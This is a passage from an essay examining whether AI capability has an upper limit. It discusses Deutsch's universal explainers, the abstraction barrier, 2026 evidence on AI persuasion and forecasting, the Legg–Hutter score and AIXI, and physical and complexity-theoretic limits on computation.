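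Kelly's view of intelligence even makes a ceiling at the human level less likely. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar view and criticises the assumption that AI progresses in a line from narrow skill through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. If this view is right, machines pass people at different tasks at different times, as programs passed us at chess long before they could write an essay, so there is no single "human level" at which progress could stop.

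Kelly also argues that the limit may be close. Every physical quantity seems to be finite, he says, so intelligence is probably finite too, and he asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the maximum. If intelligence is finite, an AI with no ceiling is impossible, but the limit could still be far above the human level. We do have evidence for individual tasks, since neither Carlsen in chess nor the best biochemists in predicting protein shapes were at the maximum.

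### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch offers a more principled reason to think that no mind could be far above ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers" and that any mind that can create explanations can, in principle, understand anything that anyone can understand. General-purpose computers are similar. Any one of them can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so a new laptop differs from an old one in speed and storage but not in what it can compute. In Deutsch's view, a machine could think faster and remember more than we do, but it could not have ideas that are forever beyond us, as calculus is beyond a dog.

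If this is correct, it rules out what Bostrom called quality superintelligence, but not speed superintelligence or collective superintelligence, because both can arise from speed, memory and numbers. Deutsch replies that people could close those gaps with better tools, since they can add memory and processing power too. Perhaps they could, but a person using a computer still has to read and think at human speed.

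The phrase "given enough time and memory" also matters because real computers have limited amounts of both, which makes a huge difference in practice. Kelly makes this point against people who use the universality of computers to argue that silicon can do everything a brain can. The same objection applies to Deutsch. Suppose a machine finds in a month a proof that would take a mathematician ten thousand years to find. She could understand the proof in Deutsch's sense, but only the machine has the capability to produce it.

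His claim about minds is also much less certain than the fact about computers. Alan Turing proved that a universal computing machine is possible, but nobody has proved that the human ability to explain things is universal in a similar way. People have explained a great deal, which is some evidence for the claim, but we would not necessarily notice the explanations we cannot form.

### The abstraction barrier

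A machine that thinks much faster than a person may still be limited to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the "abstraction barrier" and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have turned their experience into words and symbols. A model can recombine the concepts in that text, but it may be unable to form new ones from raw observation.

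Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual amount of text, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. This is plausible, but no individual from that period could have done it either. Developing the theory took many generations of people who could observe the planets and run experiments. A fair test would give a large group of models the same opportunities, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training through interaction with the world might overcome the barrier.

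The philosophical basis for the barrier is disputed. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that physical processes count as computation only because an experiencing agent divides them into meaningful states. He concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness by imitating conscious behaviour, but that computation alone can never make it conscious. This does not settle what a computer can do, because capability depends on results, and a proof produced by a simulated mathematician is still a proof.

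There is also some evidence against a strict barrier. Shah and colleagues mention that later versions of DeepMind's Go program reached superhuman strength by playing themselves, without learning from human games. Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning because its rules are exact and every game ends with a clear winner. Feedback in physics and medicine is much slower and messier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be a better test, since it would count against the barrier if it rests on a concept that no mathematician had thought of. It might instead be a very long recombination of known ideas, and nobody yet understands it well enough to tell.

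Even a strict barrier might not keep machines near the human level. Genewein and colleagues think such a barrier could hold a single AI at that level while large groups of fast copies went well beyond it. But these groups would still depend on people for new concepts, a serious handicap in any science whose existing concepts are wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

A more cautious form of scepticism holds that human performance is close to the best possible at some important tasks. The headroom of a task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real-world tasks have as much headroom as chess. They gave forecasting and persuasion as examples of tasks with little headroom, because the outcomes depend so much on chance.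 Prospect reports that they also think AI will probably remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions.

Unlike most claims about a ceiling on AI's abilities, the one in "AI as Normal Technology" led to predictions that people can check. The paper predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

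*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes these predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The evidence from 2026 is less decisive, but it goes against the predictions more than it supports them.

### Persuasion in 2026

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

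The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some groups prepared a lot. The researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Both columns in the table are in percentage points.

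| Persuader | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI clearly outperformed every group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and the largest was four points below the AI's.

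Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made its replies as short and slow as the debaters', its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

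This result partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the AI's arguments were no better than a good debater's, only more numerous. But a debater who cannot write 300 words in a second lacks the AI's capability, however good her sentences are. Deutsch's concession that machines might surpass us in speed and memory is therefore larger than it sounds, since speed alone was apparently enough to beat world champions at their own specialty.

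None of this directly tests the prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment came closer, because it asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But many people are glad to give a few pence to a children's charity, so it is hard to call this acting against their interests. The experiment does not show that an AI could persuade somebody to hand over their savings more easily than an experienced fraudster could.

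The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable lasting effect either. So the results are strong evidence against the claim that human persuasion is near its limit in short text conversations, but they leave open how much AI could change people's minds permanently.

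### Forecasting in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting looked safe at the start of 2026, but less so by September. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that compares people with machines, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the best AI systems were level with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth.

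The Cup is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The prediction was specifically about geopolitics, but the Cup covers a wide variety of questions. It also ranks entrants individually, so it provides little evidence of how AI would do against a team. The best human forecasters already use AI for research, so it is hard to tell how well humans now forecast unaided.

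AI may also be worse at the forecasts that matter most for decisions. A government usually wants to know what would happen if it adopted a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such conditional questions, though they were waiting for better tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters but not pull meaningfully ahead, so a tie is compatible with their prediction. If forecasting has little room for improvement, AI should get only slightly better before chance prevents either side from improving further. Otherwise, AI should soon take a clear lead. Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, expects it to. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, he says that the firm's own superforecaster "knows that these things are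 going to surpass him". Schwarz has an interest in saying so, but the next few tournaments should show whether he is right.

An older result suggests that ordinary forecasters, at least, are far from the limit. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Anyone who had measured only the regular forecasters might have concluded that events 300 days away were too random to predict so well. Measuring only superforecasters could lead to the same mistake, though the study doesn't show that they too can be beaten by a wide margin.

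### Tasks with and without headroom

At some tasks, people can already perform as well as possible. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and an attentive adult can learn to make none. A superintelligence could play faster, but it could never get a better result against such a player. The limit is easy to identify in this case because the game has fixed rules and few positions. It is much harder to tell whether the best election forecasters have reached the limit of what is possible or only the limit of what people can do.

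The best possible result at a task depends only on the task, but the best human result also depends on brain size, neuron speed and lifespan, so there is no general reason for the two to match. They match when a task is simple enough for people to master completely, and they may nearly match when the outcome depends mostly on chance. In chess and in persuading strangers by text, the best possible result turned out to be far better than the best human result.

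Walsh criticises the idea that machines will start to improve rapidly once they reach human intelligence. He places humans on a spectrum of intelligence that includes cockroaches and mice, and says that nothing about our position makes it a tipping point. By the same reasoning, there is no special reason for machine ability to stop at our level, so knowing what people can do does not tell us where it will stop. Fixing the ceiling for a particular capability requires finding out what the best possible performance would be.

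## The mathematical maximum of intelligence

Under one mathematical theory, intelligence has a provable maximum. The theory combines the Legg–Hutter score, which averages performance over all tasks, with AIXI, the idealised agent that attains the highest score. It defines the best possible average without studying each task separately, which is normally how we find the best possible performance at a task. If we could work out from this maximum what an ASI could do, the argument that no upper limit can be fixed in advance would fail.

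### How the Legg–Hutter score works

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any system, including people, flies and chatbots. An IQ score was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

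An environment is anything that responds to an agent's action with an observation and a reward, after which the agent acts again. The reward replaces instructions because we cannot explain a goal to every possible machine, just as a trainer uses food because she cannot explain a trick to a dog. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when somebody tosses two coins, and it keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, no agent, however intelligent, can do better than always guessing one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

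Legg and Hutter get a single score by averaging an agent's rewards over all environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Simpler ones get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because it continues the simpler pattern, and Legg and Hutter want their score to reward the same preference for simplicity.

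They measure an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ in bits. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which lies between 0 and 1.

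The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. No agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

### How AIXI reaches the maximum

AIXI initially assumes that it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it eliminates the environments that conflict with what it has seen. It then calculates the average reward from each possible course of action across the remaining environments, and takes the first step of the best course.

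No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, because the score is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, and AIXI maximises that average.

The maximum therefore applies to an average across environments, and Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every one. One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the 13th note, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would probably die in this environment, and it has the highest average score only because environments where such patterns continue have more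 weight.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because AIXI would have to run every possible program to find the simplest ones that fit its observations. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all the ones that don't. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can nevertheless get as close to the top score as we like. Their version of the score gives later rewards less weight, so an agent can do well by memorising what AIXI would do in the first k steps. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, the steps after step 100 make up 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the total weight, so a table of what AIXI would do in the first 100 steps would score within 0.006 of AIXI.

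However, even if the agent could receive only one of two possible signals at each step, the table would need about 10^30 entries, and no general program can work out what all of them should be. The proof shows that the table exists, but not that anyone could write it. Genewein and colleagues mention algorithms that are guaranteed to approach AIXI as they get more computing power. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains, so we can infer little from these guarantees about what anyone could achieve with a realistic budget.

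### A toy version with four worlds

The following example, which assumes that only four environments exist, shows how much a small difference in score can hide. The complexities are invented and much too small, but the arithmetic works the same way with realistic ones.

| World | Complexity in bits | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coin tosses | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
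| Noughts and crosses | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Designing medicines | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total score | | | 0.6125 | 0.6135 | 0.6260 |

Agent A cannot design medicines, while agent B designs the best possible medicine for every illness, which raises B's score by less than 0.001. If A instead improved its reward at chess from 0.90 to 0.91, its score would rise by 0.00125, and by this measure it would be more intelligent than B.

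The same thing happens with infinitely many environments. Because the weights add up to a finite total, there is always a level of complexity above which all the environments together have almost no weight. An agent that matched AIXI in every simpler environment would be extremely close to the maximum, even if it failed in the infinitely many others. An environment that takes a million bits to describe has a weight with about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point.

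Legg and Hutter themselves point out that a very complex world can be easy, such as one that gives the full reward no matter what the agent does. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists as a recurring problem that the score weights environments by a universal formula instead of by how hard they are. Some very hard problems are also simple to describe. The rules of chess fit on a page and the Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence, so progress on them could raise the score noticeably. The score gives little weight to tasks that are both hard and full of detail, which probably include much of medicine.

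### Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

In "Can Intelligence Explode?", Hutter asks whether recursive self-improvement could still lead to an intelligence explosion if intelligence has a maximum. An upper bound seems to rule one out, and he agrees that it would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to reach.

In a world that consists only of chess, a perfect strategy exists, because a program could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. No feasible computer could follow that many lines, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

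Hutter then supposes that perfect play has an intelligence of I = 1, and that at time t the best program has an intelligence of t. Progress on this scale is steady and ends at 1. But one could equally well measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I). A program with I = 0.9 then scores 10, one with 0.99 scores 100, and one with 0.999 scores 1,000. On this second scale intelligence goes to infinity as t approaches 1, although the programs play the same games.

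He finds the original scale more plausible, since adding 0.001 to a program's intelligence should make it only slightly more intelligent, whatever its starting level. He therefore does not think the infinity in this example would be a real explosion. He adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess, and that intelligence in it may be genuinely unbounded, though it need not be.

Even if the score is bounded, Hutter thinks that very small differences near the top could matter enormously. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which survived or gained power, as a split second decides a race. He admits that the analogy is weak. A split second matters in a race because only the order of the runners counts, and most of what we want from an ASI is not a contest. The toy example gives a better reason to take small differences seriously, because an agent can gain 0.001 by learning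 to do something its rivals cannot do at all.

Hutter leaves open how far below the maximum humans are. If we are far below it, machines could become incomprehensibly more intelligent than us and still not reach it. If we are close to it, machines would differ from us mainly in their speed and in how much information they had. We could then record what they did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that any mind can understand similarly implies that such machines would not be beyond our understanding.

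Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out, partly because behaviour once called irrational has often turned out to make sense given the person's actual goals. But like Shah and colleagues, he sees no good argument for placing humans near the top.

We cannot calculate how far humans fall below the maximum score, because the complexities in the formula are not computable. Even if we knew that the gap was only 0.001, we would not know whether it consisted of slightly better chess or of every medicine we have not invented.

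### Why the maximum depends on the scale

Hutter's two ways of measuring chess programs are an example of a more general problem. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them.

His first example is the Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a simpler measure of strength, with some constants added. On the simpler measure, a player who is twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of beating them. The table applies the rating formula to a player who keeps improving against the same opponent.

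| Share of points won | Elo lead | Strength relative to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 382 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 798 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,200 | 999 |

The player's progress has almost stopped when measured by share of points, but it is steady when measured by Elo and exponential when measured by strength. Ord observes that people describe progress in computer chess as linear because they use Elo, when they could just as well call it exponential.

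His other example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If a system completes a share r of its tasks correctly, it averages 1/(1 − r) tasks per failure. Hutter used this formula to stretch his scale. When r reaches 100%, the mean time between failures becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. It might still lack creativity or be unable to learn anything new. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original equations gave an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

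A change of scale like this alters how far each agent is from the top but not the order of the agents. If AIXI is the best agent before the change, it is still the best afterwards, so the claim that there is a best agent does not depend on the units. The upper limit of 1 also comes partly from an assumption made for convenience. Legg and Hutter required the total reward in every environment to be at most 1 so that they would not have to choose how much future rewards should count. This requirement bounds the score even if some environments always leave room for improvement.

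### Why AIXI depends on the reference machine

Every Legg–Hutter score assumes a particular reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Choosing a different machine can change even the ranking of agents. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an early statement of the theory, treats the choice as harmless. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the complexity of each environment by at most a constant. The paper therefore fixes one machine throughout.

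But adding ten bits to a program divides its weight by about a thousand. Suppose a different machine could describe drug design in the toy example in one bit but needed ten for the coin game. Agent A would then score about 0.363 and agent B about 0.863. The same skill at designing medicines would now add half a point, although neither agent had changed.

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. If AIXI runs a hospital, for example, we can pick a fixed rule, such as prescribing bed rest to every patient, and a reference machine that makes one strange environment very simple to describe. In this environment everything is normal as long as AIXI follows the rule, but once AIXI breaks it, it never receives any reward again.

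With the right machine, AIXI gives this environment a probability of about 99%. Its experience cannot lower that figure, because the strange environment looks exactly like a normal one to an agent that follows the rule. Any other treatment therefore has an expected reward of at most 0.0099, so AIXI will prescribe bed rest as long as the expected reward of bed rest is above 0.01. If a few patients recover by themselves, it may never try a drug.

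An AIXI of this kind can come as close as we like to the lowest possible score when judged by an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as well as AIXI when judged by some reference machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" and that their result undermines all existing claims that it is optimal.

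Pure prediction does not have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions by only a constant, but that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. Someone who predicts the weather finds out what happened whether or not the forecast was right. An agent that chooses treatments sees only the results of the treatments it chose, so a bad initial assumption may never be corrected.

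We could try to exclude such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One proposal requires a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with more probable hypotheses picked more often in proportion to their probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss a different exploring agent that eventually learns to act well whichever reference machine is used. To do so, it must take actions that it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. In the hospital, it would have to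 give patients drugs that would probably kill them.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to treating intelligence as software, separate from the hardware that interprets it, and proposes an upper bound on intelligence that he considers objective. In his theory, the best learner chooses the least specific rule that fits its examples, whereas AIXI prefers the shortest, so he avoids having to measure the length of programs. But he proves the bound only for a fixed "abstraction layer", roughly the part of the world that a given body or computer can register and act on, and he assumes that all tasks within that layer are equally likely. A different body would have a different maximum, so the bound applies to how well a particular machine could learn, but not to how far its successors could go with better sensors and hardware.

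The theory is still useful despite its dependence on a reference machine, because with a sensible choice of machine, an agent close to AIXI would probably be extraordinarily capable. But the mathematics does not determine which choices are sensible, so the maximum is a matter of judgement rather than a fixed fact about the universe like the speed of light.

### When a score levels off

Jeffrey Arle's "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis" is the idea that intelligence approaches a limit. If intelligence means the Legg–Hutter score, it certainly has a limit. The important question is whether a system's capabilities must level off when its score does.

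They need not. Suppose an AI masters one new class of environments each year, and each class has half the weight of the one before. After n years its score is

1 − 1/2^n

The score is 0.5 after one year, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after ten. On a graph, progress would appear to have almost stopped by then, but the AI learned as many new kinds of task in the tenth year as in the first. In Walsh's example of halving improvements, too, whether the system's abilities stop growing depends on what the number measures.

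The mistake is also possible in the other direction. A system's mean time between failures can rise to infinity while the tasks it can do stay the same.

A score that levels off is better evidence of a limit when it measures a single capability directly, but we still need to know why it levelled off. In the coin game, we can prove that an agent that stops improving at 50% has reached the best possible result, because we know all the rules. If a medical AI stopped improving after curing 50% of patients with some disease, we could not tell from the score alone whether the other half were incurable or needed a drug that the AI had not thought of.

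## Limits set by physics, computation and logic

We know all the rules of the coin game but not all the rules of the real world. Physicists and mathematicians still know enough of them to have derived some limits that apply to every possible machine, and Genewein and colleagues list the main ones. The physical limits are extremely far above what brains and present computers can reach. The limits from computation and logic affect more familiar problems, but they rule out less than people often think.

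### Landauer's limit on energy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. When it resets a bit to 0 regardless of whether the bit was 0 or 1, two possible states become one, so the bit becomes less disordered. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

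E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for at most

20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

erasures a second.

How close the brain comes to this limit depends on how much computing it does, which is very uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence and thought that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough. His main estimates ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. One operation may erase many bits, but even if each erased 1,000, the limit would allow 7 × 10^18 operations a second on 20 watts, 7,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

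Computer chips are much further from the limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. If each operation again takes 1,000 erasures, Landauer's minimum for that work is about 0.003 watts, so the chip at full power uses over 200,000 times the minimum.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 chip already has the computing power of a brain, yet nobody can make one do everything a person can. Intelligence also requires the right software, which Carlsmith's estimate assumes and which he warned might be very hard to create.

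Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle give off less heat, as *What are the limits of superintelligence?* mentions. It would need extra memory and steps, and would still have to erase the records of any errors it corrected.

### Bremermann's limit and Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics and concluded that a system of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second.

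The physicist Seth Lloyd reached a similar figure in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). He started from a theorem that a system with average energy E can change into a clearly different state at most 4E/h times a second. He then imagined an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, occupies one litre and devotes all the energy in its mass to computing:

4mc² / h ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second

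Lloyd's bound is more than 10^35 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A one-kilogram machine that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 200 years to reach the bound if engineers made it 1.5 times faster every year, the rate at which Genewein and colleagues say computing power per dollar has grown.

Engineers would almost certainly have to stop far short of Lloyd's bound on computing speed. Lloyd calculated that the contents of a laptop running at that speed would be at hundreds of millions of degrees, and controlling it would be like controlling a nuclear explosion. A machine made of solid parts can use only a tiny fraction of the energy in its mass. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of what anyone could build, though it shows that infinite speed is impossible.

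### The Bekenstein bound on memory

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on storage in 1981 from his work on black holes. An object that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy in its mass, can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. For something with the mass and size of a brain, 1.4 kilograms and a radius of 7 centimetres, this comes to about 2.5 × 10^42 bits.

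A brain holds around 10^15 bits if it has a few hundred trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and each stores a few bits. The largest solid-state drives sold today hold about as much. The storage of either could increase by a factor of 10^27 before reaching the Bekenstein bound, the physical limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. Only a black hole reaches that limit, and nobody knows how to run a program on one.

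### The speed of light and large minds

The speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, limits how large a mind can be before signals take too long to coordinate its parts. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, so they need at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought at the same speed as a brain could therefore be as wide as a small country and still coordinate its parts as well as a brain does.

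The faster a mind thinks, the longer a signal delay would seem to it. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres around the Earth to its far side, a delay that people hardly notice in conversation. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, it would seem like 18 and a half hours, and a reply would take as long again.

A superintelligence spread over large distances might do better as many smaller minds that work separately and exchange messages. The speed of light limits how closely they can coordinate, but they can still do a great deal between messages.

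### Exponential growth in a search problem

Even Lloyd's laptop would be of little use for solving some problems by trying every answer. Suppose a doctor must decide which of n drugs to give a patient. She has a list of rules, each with three conditions of which at least one must hold, such as "give drug A, or withhold drug B, or give drug C". She can quickly check any one combination against the list. But each drug can be given or withheld, so there are 2^n combinations, and every extra drug doubles the number. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

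The table shows how long it would take to try every combination with a computer that checks a billion a second and with one a million times faster.

| Drugs | Combinations | A billion checks a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 39 billion years | 39,000 years |

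A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more drugs in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If the problem took n² steps instead of 2^n, the same computer could handle 1,000 times as many drugs. Even the ultimate laptop, at one operation per check, could try every combination of only 193 drugs in a year.

A better method helps more than a better computer. Researchers have long known methods that solve 3-SAT in roughly 1.31^n steps, ignoring smaller factors. With one of these, the ultimate laptop could handle almost 500 drugs in a year.

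### P, NP and what nobody has proved

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems whose yes answers a computer can check within such a time, given the right evidence. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a given combination obeys all the rules. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, which is the question of whether P equals NP.

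Proving that no better solution exists can be much harder than checking a solution someone has found. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an attempt to find the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route whose length anyone could check. Proving that no route was shorter took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

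The same example shows that counting possibilities can be a misleading way to estimate a problem's difficulty. The number of routes has about 99,000 digits, so no physical computer could try them all, yet the researchers solved the problem exactly. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, but NP-completeness concerns whether any method can solve every case quickly. A particular case may be much easier, and an approximate answer is often easier still to find.

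Most computer scientists think that P does not equal NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, gives two main reasons. The first is that many people have looked for fast methods for NP-complete problems and failed, though the post does not treat this as mathematical evidence. The second, which it presents as more persuasive, is that a fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Neither reason is a proof, so P ≠ NP is a conjecture and not yet an established limit on what an ASI could do.

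If someone does prove that P ≠ NP, the limit would give people no advantage over machines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that it might plausibly apply to human brains as much as to electronic computers. A doctor, for example, cannot quickly solve every case of the drug problem either.

A proof that P ≠ NP may be getting closer. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture, although this does not prove that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently, and the new results imply that no method that uses only addition and multiplication can do the same for permanents. The Czech site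 Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* that three independent programs accepted Anthropic's formal proof, but it found no documented full review by human experts.

The next day OpenAI claimed to have found exactly how fast computers can multiply two such tables, a calculation that AI models perform constantly. According to Root.cz, the paper gives a method that needs about n^2.25 steps for tables with n rows and proves that no method of that kind has a smaller exponent. Doubling n would multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. If the proof is right, an AI has found an exact limit, but only on how the work grows in one type of calculation. A system that multiplied tables at the best possible rate could still have almost any level of ability at medicine.

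### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

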